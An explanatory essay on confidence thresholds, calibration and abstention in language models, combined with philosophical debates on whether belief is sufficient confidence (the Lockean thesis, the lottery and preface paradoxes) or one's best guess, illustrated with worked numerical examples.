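# Guessing, believing and answering: confidence thresholds and the cost of withholding uncertain information

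## What do guess, belief, confidence and calibration mean?

A confidence threshold is the level of confidence above which one answers a question and below which one says "I don't know". People apply thresholds loosely in conversation, and more carefully in exams that deduct marks for errors. Engineers build them into language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to reduce false statements. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, ask what separates a guess from a belief. Researchers in statistics and machine learning study how many errors a threshold prevents and how many correct answers it withholds.

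Suppose a user asks an assistant who directed an obscure film. The assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that it was Varga and a 15% chance that it was the next most likely candidate. The remaining 45% is spread across many other names, each with less than 15%.

The assistant can answer plainly: "Varga directed it." The user then has a name but can't distinguish this answer from one given with 99% confidence. The assistant can instead add a hedge: "My best guess is Varga, but I'm only about 40% sure." This warns the user that the name is more likely wrong than right. Or it can abstain by saying "I don't know," as it would if its best candidate stood at only 2%. The user then learns that the assistant's confidence fell short of some level, but not what that level was or that one name was well ahead of the rest.

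Much of the work on false statements by language models considers only answering and abstaining. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that hedging is a separate option, because it keeps the information and marks it as doubtful. Hedges in words are less exact than numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average is very close to the probability for Varga, but a listener who hears "possibly Varga" could take it to mean a much higher or lower one.

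### The terms, applied to the film

Confidence is a degree of belief, such as 40%. Philosophers call it credence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov, 2026) defines a language model's confidence as the probability that its own answer is correct. Confidence is usually treated as a probability, but according to the philosopher Genin, John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921 that degrees of belief might have only an order (more sure of this than of that), and that some pairs might not be comparable at all.

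A guess is the answer someone picks as the best available, however confident they are in it. "Varga" is a good guess even though it is probably false. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives the example of a student choosing among four law schools, where 38% of past applicants went to Yale and fewer went to each of the others. "Yale" is a good answer to "Where do you think he'll go?" If the question is "Will he go to Yale or not?", the better guess is "not", at 62%. The confidence that he'll go to Yale is the same in both cases, so whether a guess is good depends on the question it answers.

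Following Horowitz's *Guesswork* (2026), this report defines a guess as a choice of one proposition over another with the aim of choosing truly. In everyday speech "I guess" signals doubt, but a guess in this sense doesn't require it. Picking "an apple is a fruit" over "the moon is made of green cheese" counts as a guess, even though nobody would doubt the answer. Horowitz concedes that readers who think guessing implies ignorance can take her usage as a stipulation.

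Belief is taking a claim to be true. It is all-or-nothing, so one either believes that Varga directed the film or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls this qualitative or full belief, as opposed to degrees of belief. The belief that Varga directed the film is true or false, whereas a confidence of 40% is neither, though Horowitz notes that it can be closer to the truth or further from it. Whether 40% confidence could ever be enough for belief is disputed.

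The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) describes an assertion as a speech act in which a speaker claims that something holds. The plain answer asserts that Varga directed the film. The hedged answer makes a weaker claim, roughly that Varga is the leading candidate at about 40%, which can be true even if someone else directed it. Abstaining asserts nothing about the film. Because the assistant has a candidate, its "I don't know" also counts as withholding.

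*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a candidate answer only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds a confidence threshold, *t*. The user sees "Varga" if *t* is 0.3 and "I don't know" if it is 0.5. The right value of *t* depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. If the system answers 120 of 200 film questions and gets 90 right, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy on answered questions is 75%.

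### How sure one is, and what one says

Confidence is a private state, and so is belief on most accounts, whereas answering and abstaining are public acts. The states and the acts are easy to mix up, and much of the confusion about "the line between guessing and knowing" comes from doing so.

Someone who is 40% sure of Varga may shout the name at a pub quiz but leave it out of a printed festival programme, even though their confidence is the same in both cases. Dorst and Mandelkern therefore separate the mental state of guessing from the act of voicing a guess. They treat "I don't want to guess" as a way of opting out of the question, which a person can do even when they have a favourite answer.

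The standard for asserting something can therefore differ from the standard for believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists separate proposals that make knowledge the standard for asserting, for acting and for believing, and one can accept the standard for asserting while rejecting the one for believing. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, gives a case where the two seem to differ. A person with one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery can reasonably think that she will lose, but she can't reasonably assert it outright or sell the ticket for a penny on that basis.

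The reverse is also possible. In an exam that allows no blanks, a candidate who believes the answer is B and one who only leans towards B tick the same box, so a marker can't tell from their answer sheets whether their states of mind differ in any important way.

With language models, the confidence threshold sometimes applies only to the act of answering. Terven and colleagues test one arrangement in which a fixed model produces the answers and a separate scoring step decides which to release. Raising the threshold *t* lets fewer answers through but does not change the model.

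### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold is only as good as the confidence figures we apply it to, and those figures can be good or bad in two ways.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often answers are correct. With perfect calibration, 40% of the answers given 40% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

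Yona and colleagues use a simple example to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The table compares this model (A) with two invented ones. All three answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Confidence in its answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | Released at *t* = 0.7 |
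|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 (60 right) | Yes | 0.50 | None |
| B | 90% on 50 (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | Yes | 0.81 | 50 answers, 45 right |
| C | 99% on 50 (45 right), 90% on 50 (15 right) | No | 0.81 | 100 answers, 60 right |

No threshold helps model A, because any threshold below 0.6 releases all its answers and any threshold of 0.6 or higher releases none. Model B gains a lot from a threshold, which withholds half its answers and raises accuracy among those released from 60% to 90%. Model C ranks its answers exactly as B does, so they have the same AUROC, but C's confidence scores are so inflated that a threshold of 0.7 withholds nothing.

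Model C's fault is much easier to fix than model A's. A few hundred marked answers are enough to show that C is right about 90% of the time when it says "99%" and 30% of the time when it says "90%". Replacing its stated figures with the observed ones turns it into model B. Terven and colleagues do something similar when they fit a curve from raw scores to observed success on 500 questions. Relabelling can't fix model A, because it gives every answer the same label, which provides no information about which answers are more likely to be right.

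The squared error of the confidence figures, known as the Brier score, combines both qualities. For each answer one takes the gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages. The result splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how much success rates differ between answers with different confidence, so it is a measure of discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, and for the three models above it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and Model B scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. Lower scores are better, so Model B does better than Model A even though they have the same calibration error.

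Something close to model A occurs in practice. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models state with the agreement among ten repeated answers, over 842 questions. Stated confidence, once rescaled, had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed near the overall success rate of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never went above 50%. Agreement had a better Brier score and twice the resolution, so someone choosing on calibration error alone would have picked the measure that was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

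### Where to read a model's confidence

The assistant's 40% confidence in the film example was an assumption. In practice, someone has to get that figure from the model, and there are several ways to do it.

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask it for a number. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) used prompts in which each answer came with a line such as "Confidence: 19%". The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply.

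Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a less direct method, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then asks whether that answer is true or false, and the experimenter reads off the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word, so the model never has to write a number. Terven and colleagues compute this probability from the model's raw scores for the two words alone, so the probabilities of "True" and "False" add up to 1.

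One can also ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and count the replies. If 20 of 50 replies name Varga and no other name appears more often, agreement is 0.4. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) defines agreement this way and warns against reading it as the probability that an answer is correct, since a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it every time. In the paper's data, GPT-4.1 gave the same reply at least 80% of the time on most of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the reason for the warning does not depend on its age. Repeated answers show what the model is likely to say next time and are only indirect evidence of what is true.

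These readings can differ for the same answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the probability that models assigned to the option they chose, a measure similar to P(True). Across 30 models, the average correlation on individual questions was 0.135, which is very weak. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked several readings through the same conversations with one Qwen model. As the user kept talking, stated confidence fell even when accuracy didn't change, while P(True) hardly changed unless the user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer.

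It is also unsettled which measure of confidence is best. Contrary to Ghosh and colleagues, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence performed much better than agreement between replies, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two model families, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. However, the test used only 100 trivia questions, with eight or nine errors per model, and measured agreement using just three extra replies. Ghosh and colleagues used models of at most 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that which measure performs best can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

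A model's measured confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Of the 15,000 numerical confidence ratings that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet when the same models gained one point for a correct answer, lost two for an error and scored zero for passing, they passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher. A model that was 90% sure should have answered all of them. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means little unless one states which measure of confidence it applies to and how one obtained that measure.

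### What "it is a continuum" can mean

People who doubt that there is a real line between guessing and believing often say that it is all a continuum. The phrase can stand for at least three claims:

- Confidence comes in degrees.
- No sharp point on the scale of confidence divides guess from belief.
- Guess and belief do not differ in kind.

Almost everyone accepts that confidence comes in degrees, even Keynes, who had doubts about measuring and comparing them. But it is questionable whether this proves that guess and belief do not differ in kind.

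Things that lie on a continuous scale can still differ in kind. Warm and cold water differ only in how much heat they have, and nobody can name the exact temperature at which one becomes the other. But water that cools enough turns to ice, which has a different structure and behaves differently, even though temperature varies continuously below freezing just as it does above. A difference in kind doesn't need a sharp boundary either. Butter softens over a range of temperatures, with no exact melting point, and solid butter still differs from liquid.

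Guess and belief might differ in degree, like warm and cold, or in kind, like water and ice. Both possibilities are consistent with confidence taking any value between 40% and 99%. Under the definition of a guess given earlier, people can guess something they are certain of, so guess and belief are not opposite ends of one scale. Claims that they lie on a continuum make sense only if "guess" means a mere guess, an answer picked with little confidence.

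Philosophers have proposed differences in kind. Horowitz reports L. Jonathan Cohen's view that guessing is a substitute for proper reasoning, and Ernest Sosa's that a mere guess aims at the truth but lacks the guesser's higher-order endorsement. On a view like Sosa's, a quiz contestant whose hunches are right nine times in ten may still be merely guessing if she has no idea whether to trust them. Silva, in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, argues instead that believing, thinking and being sure all reduce to passing some threshold of conviction. If he is right, Varga's name falls short of a belief only because there is too little conviction behind it.

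## Is there a level of confidence at which a guess becomes a belief?

If belief is just high confidence, the assistant's guess of "Varga" becomes a belief once its confidence rises far enough above 40%. The philosopher Richard Foley defended a view of this kind in the 1990s. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, finds two claims in it. The first is that to believe something is to be sufficiently confident that it is true. The second is that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident in it. Foley called the second claim the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke.

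Philosophers agree on little about the threshold except that it lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit has a simple purpose. At a threshold of 0.4, a fair coin would make it rational to believe that it will land heads and also rational to believe that it will land tails. (Philosophers who treat a belief as one's best guess reject this limit, since a best guess can be improbable.)

The thesis fits much of ordinary experience. A woman's confidence that a parcel will come today might be 60% when the shop posts it, 90% when the local depot scans it and 99% when the van is two streets away. At some stage she comes to believe that it will come, and nothing seems to have changed except her confidence. The thesis would also simplify the theory of rational belief. Probability theory already has rules for how confidence should respond to evidence, and the rules for rational belief would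 follow from them.

### A lottery and a year of memories

If a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, anyone who knows the odds should be 0.999 confident that ticket 1 will lose. If the threshold for belief is 0.99, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. But someone who puts these beliefs together believes that all the tickets will lose, which has a probability of 0.

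The paradox needs four premises:

- Confidence of 0.99 or more is enough to make a belief rational.
- If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe all of them together (the conjunction rule).
- It is never rational to believe a claim and its denial at the same time.
- It is rational to be 0.999 confident that any given ticket will lose, and to believe that one ticket will win.

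The last premise, about the tickets, is true by the set-up of the lottery, so avoiding the paradox requires rejecting the threshold, the conjunction rule or the ban on contradictory beliefs.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises for a threshold of *t* in any lottery with at least 1/(1 − *t*) tickets. That is 20 tickets for 0.95, 100 for 0.99 and a million for 0.999999. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) uses such paradoxes to chart how belief relates to confidence. Lotteries of different sizes could, for instance, be used to estimate a person's threshold. If someone believes of each ticket that it will lose when there are 100 tickets, but not when there are 50, her threshold is above 0.98 and no higher than 0.99.

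The preface paradox gets its name from authors who stand by every statement in a book but admit in the preface that it must contain mistakes. In Silva's version, a person remembers 1,000 independent things about what she did last year. If she is 99% confident of each, it is rational for her to believe each one. But the chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so it is also rational to believe that at least one is false. If she follows the conjunction rule, she also believes that they are all true.

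This case is harder to dismiss than the lottery, because hardly anyone would say of their memories of last year what one can say of a lottery ticket, that nobody really believes it will lose, only that it very probably will. The case also threatens the other half of the Lockean thesis, that rational belief requires high confidence. By the conjunction rule, it is rational for her to believe that all 1,000 memories are true, although her confidence in this should be 0.00004.

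### Dropping the conjunction rule

Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, gave up the conjunction rule, and so did Foley. Giving it up is attractive because the risk of error grows with each claim added to a conjunction. Twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.28, as Silva points out, and it is hard to see how anyone could rationally believe something they know is much more likely to be false than true. Without the rule, the person in the lottery case has 1,001 beliefs, one about each ticket that it will lose and one that some ticket will win. Exactly 1,000 of these will be true, so someone who wants many true beliefs and few false ones could hardly do better.

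A confidence threshold for belief causes a problem in reasoning. People use beliefs as premises, and an argument with two premises needs both to be true. If the threshold is 0.99, two independent claims held at 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.98, which is below the threshold. Suppose a detective believes that the thief used a key and that only the gardener had one. She might not be entitled to conclude that the gardener did it until she has checked how confident she is of each premise. Foley can reply that she ought to check, because long arguments are riskier than short ones. That seems right about confidence, but it leaves unclear what her beliefs add to her levels of confidence.

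According to *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* (Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio, 2021), philosophers usually take the preface paradox to show that the Lockean thesis is untenable if we keep the conjunction rule. Requiring more confidence in each claim might preserve both, but 1,000 independent claims would each need a confidence of about 0.99999 to reach 0.99 jointly, and few people are that sure of their memories from the past year.

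### Confidence that stays high

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory is an attempt to keep the threshold and the conjunction rule together. On this theory, a rational belief needs confidence that would stay high whatever one went on to learn, as long as the news left the claim possible. In symbols, a claim X is stable if

P(X | Y) > 1/2 for every Y compatible with X

where P(X | Y) is one's confidence in X after learning Y. This comes down to a simple test. Each separate possibility in which X is true must be more probable than all the possibilities in which X is false put together.

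Suppose a woman is 0.90 confident that her keys are in her coat, 0.07 that they're in her car and 0.03 that they're in her office. "They're in my coat" passes the test, since 0.90 is more than the 0.10 left for the other two places. If we set her threshold at 0.90, she also believes weaker claims such as "they're in my coat or my car". All these beliefs are true if the keys are in her coat, so any combination of them has a probability of at least 0.90.

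"Ticket 1 will lose" fails the test. It is true if any of the other 999 tickets wins, but each of them has a probability of 0.001 of winning, which is no higher than ticket 1's. If she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her confidence that ticket 1 will lose would fall from 0.999 to 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every ticket, so it isn't rational for her to believe that any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox doesn't arise.

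However, this result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she considers only "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", there is just one way for the ticket to lose, with a probability of 0.999, and the claim passes, even though her evidence and confidence haven't changed. A defender of the theory can accept this and say that belief, like guessing, depends on the question one is asking. But then confidence alone doesn't determine what it is rational to believe.

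Dividing the possibilities finely can also rule out ordinary beliefs. Suppose the woman with 1,000 memories distinguishes every combination of true and false ones. Even the most probable combination, in which all are true, has a probability of only 0.00004. Any given memory has a far higher chance of being false, 0.01, so she can't rationally believe any of them. Staffel (2016) grants that the theory reconciles consistent beliefs, probabilistic confidence and a threshold, but argues that rational belief still can't be stably high confidence.

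### Why 0.95 and not 0.94?

Suppose the threshold for rational belief is 95% confidence, and one hiker is 95% confident of rain while another is 94% confident. They pack the same clothes and would accept almost the same bets, yet only the first can rationally believe that it will rain. It's hard to see why one percentage point should matter so much.

A Lockean can answer that the threshold for belief is vague, like the threshold for tallness. No particular millimetre makes a man tall, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres isn't. This fits Foley's description of belief-talk as a simple way to sort degrees of confidence. But if belief is like tallness, someone who knows her exact confidence may have as little use for the word "belief" as a tailor with a customer's measurements has for the word "tall".

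The threshold might instead depend on the stakes. Silva quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Greco, who looks at his computer and says without hesitation that it is 9:55. Asked to bet his life on it for a chance to win a penny, he refuses, because the clock might be slow. On Greco's account, he was maximally confident of the time until the bet came up, and then he stopped believing it. *Rationality*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, similarly describes rational people as dropping a belief when the consequences of being wrong would be too serious, or when checking again would be very easy. They can't consciously reason about whether to drop it, because doing so would already call the belief into doubt.

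Stakes at least give a reason to put the threshold in one place rather than another, and one can calculate it from the value of a true answer and how bad a false one would be. But people would then gain and lose beliefs very quickly as the stakes changed. Silva objects that people store beliefs for later use, and that knowing what others believe helps us predict what they will do in many situations. Someone who relied on 2 + 2 = 4 only at 9:55 on Tuesdays in leap years wouldn't count as believing it. A silly bet probably doesn't change what Greco believes about the time either. It seems more natural to say that he still believes it is 9:55 but won't stake his life on it.

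### Settling a question

If beliefs persist in this way, they may do something for people that confidence can't. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, whom Silva quotes, hold that believing a claim disposes a person to treat it as true in her reasoning unless something prevents it. Jonathan Weisberg adds that a believer resists reopening the question. Jackson also argues in *Settling the Unsettled* that outright belief might have several roles beyond that of credence.

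Suppose two travellers are each 97% confident that their train leaves from platform 4. Anna plans the rest of her journey on the assumption that it does. Ben allows for the 3% chance that he is wrong and leaves himself time to run to platform 7. On Ross and Schroeder's account, Anna believes that the train leaves from platform 4, while Ben may only believe that it probably does. Since they are equally confident, confidence alone can't explain the difference.

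A Lockean could say that people stop calculating once their confidence gets high enough, much as water freezes once it gets cold enough. Belief would then be a real change in how someone reasons, and a threshold would still mark where the change happens. But this works only if the change depends on confidence alone. That is doubtful, because Anna might have stopped calculating just because she was tired or in a hurry.

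Statistical evidence raises a more direct problem for thresholds. In a stock example from the philosophy of law, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and there is no evidence of which one did not. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 0.99. In a second case, a witness who is right 95% of the time says she saw a particular prisoner attack the guard. Many people would believe the witness but would not believe that a given prisoner was guilty on the numbers alone. If they are right, no threshold can be correct, because any threshold low enough to allow belief at 0.95 also allows it at 0.99.

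Silva calls evidence "merely statistical" when it supports a claim only by making it very likely. Such evidence doesn't guarantee the claim or make it the best explanation of the facts, and it isn't something one perceives or remembers. He lists Lara Buchak among the many philosophers who think one can, and often should, have high confidence without belief in such cases. Giving up the conjunction rule doesn't solve this problem, since the example involves only one claim about one prisoner.

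Still, the argument relies on intuitions, and the legal setting may distort them. Punishing someone because of a statistic can be unfair even if believing he did it is rational. Many everyday beliefs also rest on little more than statistics. Silva is convinced that nobody has stolen his bicycle from the basement of his building, though all kinds of people can get in, and presumably his main evidence is that such thefts are rare. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether statistical evidence alone is never enough for rational belief or is sometimes enough.

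### Conviction as a separate scale

Silva keeps the idea of thresholds but applies them to a different scale, which he calls degree of conviction. He defines this as roughly how strongly a person is disposed to rely on a claim by asserting it, acting on it or using it as a premise. It can be thought of as the share of relevant situations in which she would rely on the claim. Thinking that something is true takes a modest degree of conviction, being convinced takes more, and being certain takes the maximum. If one horse has a 52% chance of winning and its two rivals have 24% each, a person can reasonably think that the favourite will win without being convinced.

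Silva's main example is Sam, who is 99.9% confident that his lottery ticket will lose. Sam won't say that the ticket will lose, throw it away or plan on its losing. He relies only on the claim that it will very probably lose. When the news reports that it has lost, he isn't at all surprised. So he has very high confidence that it will lose, but low conviction. His conviction that it will win is also low. Conviction therefore can't be a probability, because Sam's confidence in losing and in winning must add up to 1, while his degrees of conviction can both be close to 0.

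A person like Sam is surely possible, and one possible case is enough to show that someone can be highly confident of something without believing it. It doesn't show that this is usual, or that other ticket-holders should be like Sam. Many people in his position would happily say "I think I'll lose", and Holguín considers that a reasonable thing to think. Silva himself accepts that one can rationally think, on the odds alone, that a horse with a 52% chance will win. It would be strange if 52% were enough to think that something will happen and 99.9% were not.

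### Should one answer only if one knows?

According to Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm of assertion, one should assert something only if one knows it. Before the draw, Sam shouldn't say "This ticket is a loser", however likely that is, because he doesn't know it. Suppose he then reads that ticket 512 won, in a newspaper that misprints one result in 500. He is 99.8% confident that ticket 512 won, slightly less than he was that his own ticket would lose. Yet most people would let him assert that ticket 512 won, and would say he knows it if the newspaper is right. If so, whether one should answer doesn't depend on reaching a particular level of confidence.

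The norm explains why the assistant shouldn't just say "Varga directed it" when it is only 40% confident. Greco, whom Silva quotes, observes that a plain claim expresses more confidence than the same claim prefaced by "more likely than not", "very probably" or even "with at least 99% probability". A user who hears the plain answer will therefore overestimate how sure the assistant is.

The norm is much less helpful with hedged answers. The assistant may well know that Varga is its leading candidate at about 40%, and for another film it may know that its best candidate is at 2%. The norm permits it to say so in both cases but doesn't help it choose between offering a hedged guess and saying nothing. If the assistant is badly calibrated, it doesn't know that the figure is 40%, so the norm seems to forbid the hedged answer too. The user could lose out, because they might have looked up Varga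 and found that he was the director.

The norm is also hard for speakers to apply. Knowledge requires truth, so a careful speaker who is sure but wrong has broken it without any way of noticing. An engineer who wants a language model to assert only what it knows would have to measure something else, such as confidence, and decide how much of it to require.

### How much of the continuum is left?

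None of these arguments challenges the claim that confidence comes in degrees, and most depend on it because they compare a confidence of 0.999 with belief.

The claim that no sharp point on the scale divides guess from belief is also well supported. It is consistent with a vague threshold, and with one that moves with the stakes, since that gives no single dividing point for all occasions. The stability theory allows a sharp threshold, such as 0.90 for the lost keys, but the figure changes with the person's probabilities and with how she divides up the possibilities. If the usual intuitions about the prisoners and Sam are right, the scale of confidence contains no dividing point at all, sharp or vague.

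It is less clear that guesses and beliefs are the same kind of state. The lottery and preface paradoxes don't refute this claim for anyone willing to drop the conjunction rule. Ross and Schroeder's argument is a stronger objection, because reasoning from an assumption is a different activity from weighing odds, even if people usually do the former because they are highly confident in the assumption. On Silva's account, belief differs in kind from confidence, but a tentative opinion and a firm conviction still lie on one continuous scale of reliance. The knowledge norm doesn't bear on the question, since one can follow it whatever beliefs turn out to be.

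## Is a belief simply one's best guess?

The Lockean thesis puts the threshold for belief above 50%. Some philosophers think this is far too high, because people say they believe things when they are much less confident than that. In a race with twenty horses, a woman might give the favourite a 15% chance and every other horse less. If a friend asks which horse she thinks will win, she can name the favourite without seeming irrational, though she knows it will probably lose.

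John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued for this view in *Belief Is Weak* (2016). As Holguín summarises their reasoning, belief is whatever the ordinary word "believe" stands for, "believe" means the same as "think", and thinking something takes very little evidence, so believing it does too.

The support for these premises comes from whether certain sentences sound natural or odd. "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will" sounds fine, so thinking something must require less evidence than being sure of it. "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" sounds baffling, which suggests that thinking and believing are the same thing.

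Holguín uses lotteries to argue that even less confidence is enough. Suppose one woman holds 48 of 100 tickets and 52 other people hold one each. It seems reasonable to say "I think she'll win", though her chance is only 48%. People readily answer "No one" when asked "Who are you sure will win?", so the similar question "Who do you think will win?" doesn't force them to name someone either. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, where the favourite holds ten and 990 others hold one each, her chance is 1%, and Holguín still finds "I think she'll win" acceptable. He concludes that one can rationally think something at any level of confidence above zero.

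He grants that "I don't know" would be just as reasonable in these cases, and that it becomes more tempting as the favourite's lead shrinks. The intuition seems weaker at 1%. If someone held ten tickets in a thousand, a speaker who said "I think she'll win" would surprise many listeners, and might only mean that nobody else has a better chance.

### From a guess to a thought

In Holguín's theory, a question is a set of complete answers, exactly one of which is true. "Which horse will win?" has four complete answers in a four-horse race, while "Will horse A win?" has two. A person's guess is the strongest answer she settles on, which may be a single horse or a less specific answer, such as "A or B". She thinks whatever follows from her guess together with what she is sure of. If she guesses that Varga directed the film and is sure that Varga is Hungarian, she thinks that a Hungarian directed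 it.

Some guesses are irrational. Suppose the horses' chances are 35% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 15% for D. It is reasonable to think that A will win, that A or B will, or that A, B or C will, or to have no view at all. But it would be strange to say, "There's no one horse I think will win, but I think it will be A or C," because B is more likely to win than C. Holguín calls a guess cogent if it never skips an answer that is at least as probable as one it includes. On this account, a person rationally thinks something when it follows from a cogent guess and what they are sure of.

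On this theory, becoming more confident of something can make it irrational to think it. If one bettor gives three horses chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, she can rationally think that the first will win. If another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%, he can't, because he gives the second horse a better chance, even though he is more confident in the first horse than she is. So no threshold for confidence in the first horse could allow her to think it will win without also allowing him to.

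Confidence doesn't determine what a person thinks, either. Two people can agree on all the odds, yet one thinks that A will win while the other has no opinion, and neither is making a mistake. Holguín infers that what one thinks is often a choice, much like calling heads or tails. The choice can be unconscious, and it has limits, since people can't help thinking what they are sure of. He also admits that he couldn't bring himself to think that a god exists just because it would benefit him.

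Finally, what a person thinks depends on the question, just as a good guess does. Someone who is 40% confident that Varga directed the film can think he did when the question is who directed it, and think he didn't when the question is whether Varga did, which looks like a contradiction.

### James Bond and the conjunction rule

The lottery and preface paradoxes led some Lockeans to give up the conjunction rule. Holguín keeps it as part of a more general principle called closure: if it is rational to think certain things, it is rational to think whatever follows from them. Without closure, it is hard to explain what is wrong with saying, "I think Beth will be at the party and I think Carl will, but I wouldn't say I think they both will."

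In his main test case, agents are hunting for James Bond. They give a 40% chance to London and 20% each to Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. If someone asks which city he is in, they can say that they think he's in London. If someone asks which country, Germany is the better answer, at 60%. So it seems they can think that Bond is in London without being able to think that he is in the United Kingdom, even though they know that London is in the United Kingdom.

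| Question | Best guess | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is Bond in? | London (40%) | He is in the United Kingdom |
| Which country is Bond in? | Germany (60%) | He is not in London |

Closure holds in each row of the table. Relative to the question about cities, the agents can think that Bond is in London and therefore in the United Kingdom. Relative to the question about countries, they can think that he is in Germany and therefore not in London. Closure seems to fail only if one combines "London" from the first row with "Germany" from the second.

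The same treatment applies to the lottery paradox. "Will ticket 1 win?" and "Will ticket 2 win?" are different questions, and the best guess for each is no. But if the question is "Which ticket will win?", every ticket is equally likely to win, so a cogent guess can't leave any of them out, and it isn't rational to think that ticket 1 will lose. Relative to any single question, one can't rationally think both that each ticket will lose and that one of them will win.

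If the woman with 1,000 memories asks which of them are true, her best guess is that they all are, so by Holguín's theory she can rationally think so, though it is almost certainly false. He already accepts that one can think very improbable things, so this needn't be a problem for his theory, but it makes closure much less useful. The detective who reasoned about the thief and the gardener wanted to combine her beliefs and rely on the result. Holguín can keep closure largely because he denies that thinking something entitles a person to use it as a premise in deciding what to do.

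### Being right and being informative

People can choose from several cogent guesses. Dorst and Mandelkern, who like the idea that beliefs are best guesses, explain the choice as a trade-off between being right and being informative. In their example of Latif, a law student, "He'll go somewhere" is certain to be true but doesn't help anyone who wants to know where. "He'll go to Yale" is much more helpful but also much more likely to be false.

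Their formula for the expected value of a guess *p* is

P(*p*) × J^Q

where P(*p*) is the probability that the guess is true and Q is the share of complete answers that it rules out. J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser cares about being informative. A false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth J^Q. If J is 1, informativeness adds nothing and the safest guess is best.

Latif's chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. The guess "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so at J = 16 its value is 0.38 × 16^(3/4) = 0.38 × 8 = 3.04. The table gives the values for a low, a middle and a high J, with the best guess in bold.

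| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | J = 2 | J = 4 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.07 | **3.04** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.96 | **1.36** | 2.72 |
| Yale or Stanford | 0.58 | 1/2 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 2.32 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | **1.05** | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best guess is "any of the four" when J is below about 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" when J is between 1.67 and 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" when J is higher than that.

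"Yale or Stanford" is never the best guess, whatever the value of J. It rules out two schools, as "Yale or Harvard" does, so J increases the value of both by the same factor, but it is less likely to be true (58% versus 68%). In general, if a guess includes one answer and leaves out a more probable one, swapping the two makes the guess more likely to be true and no less informative. A confidence threshold can't explain this pattern, because any threshold low enough to allow "Yale" at 38% would also allow "Yale or Stanford" at 58%.

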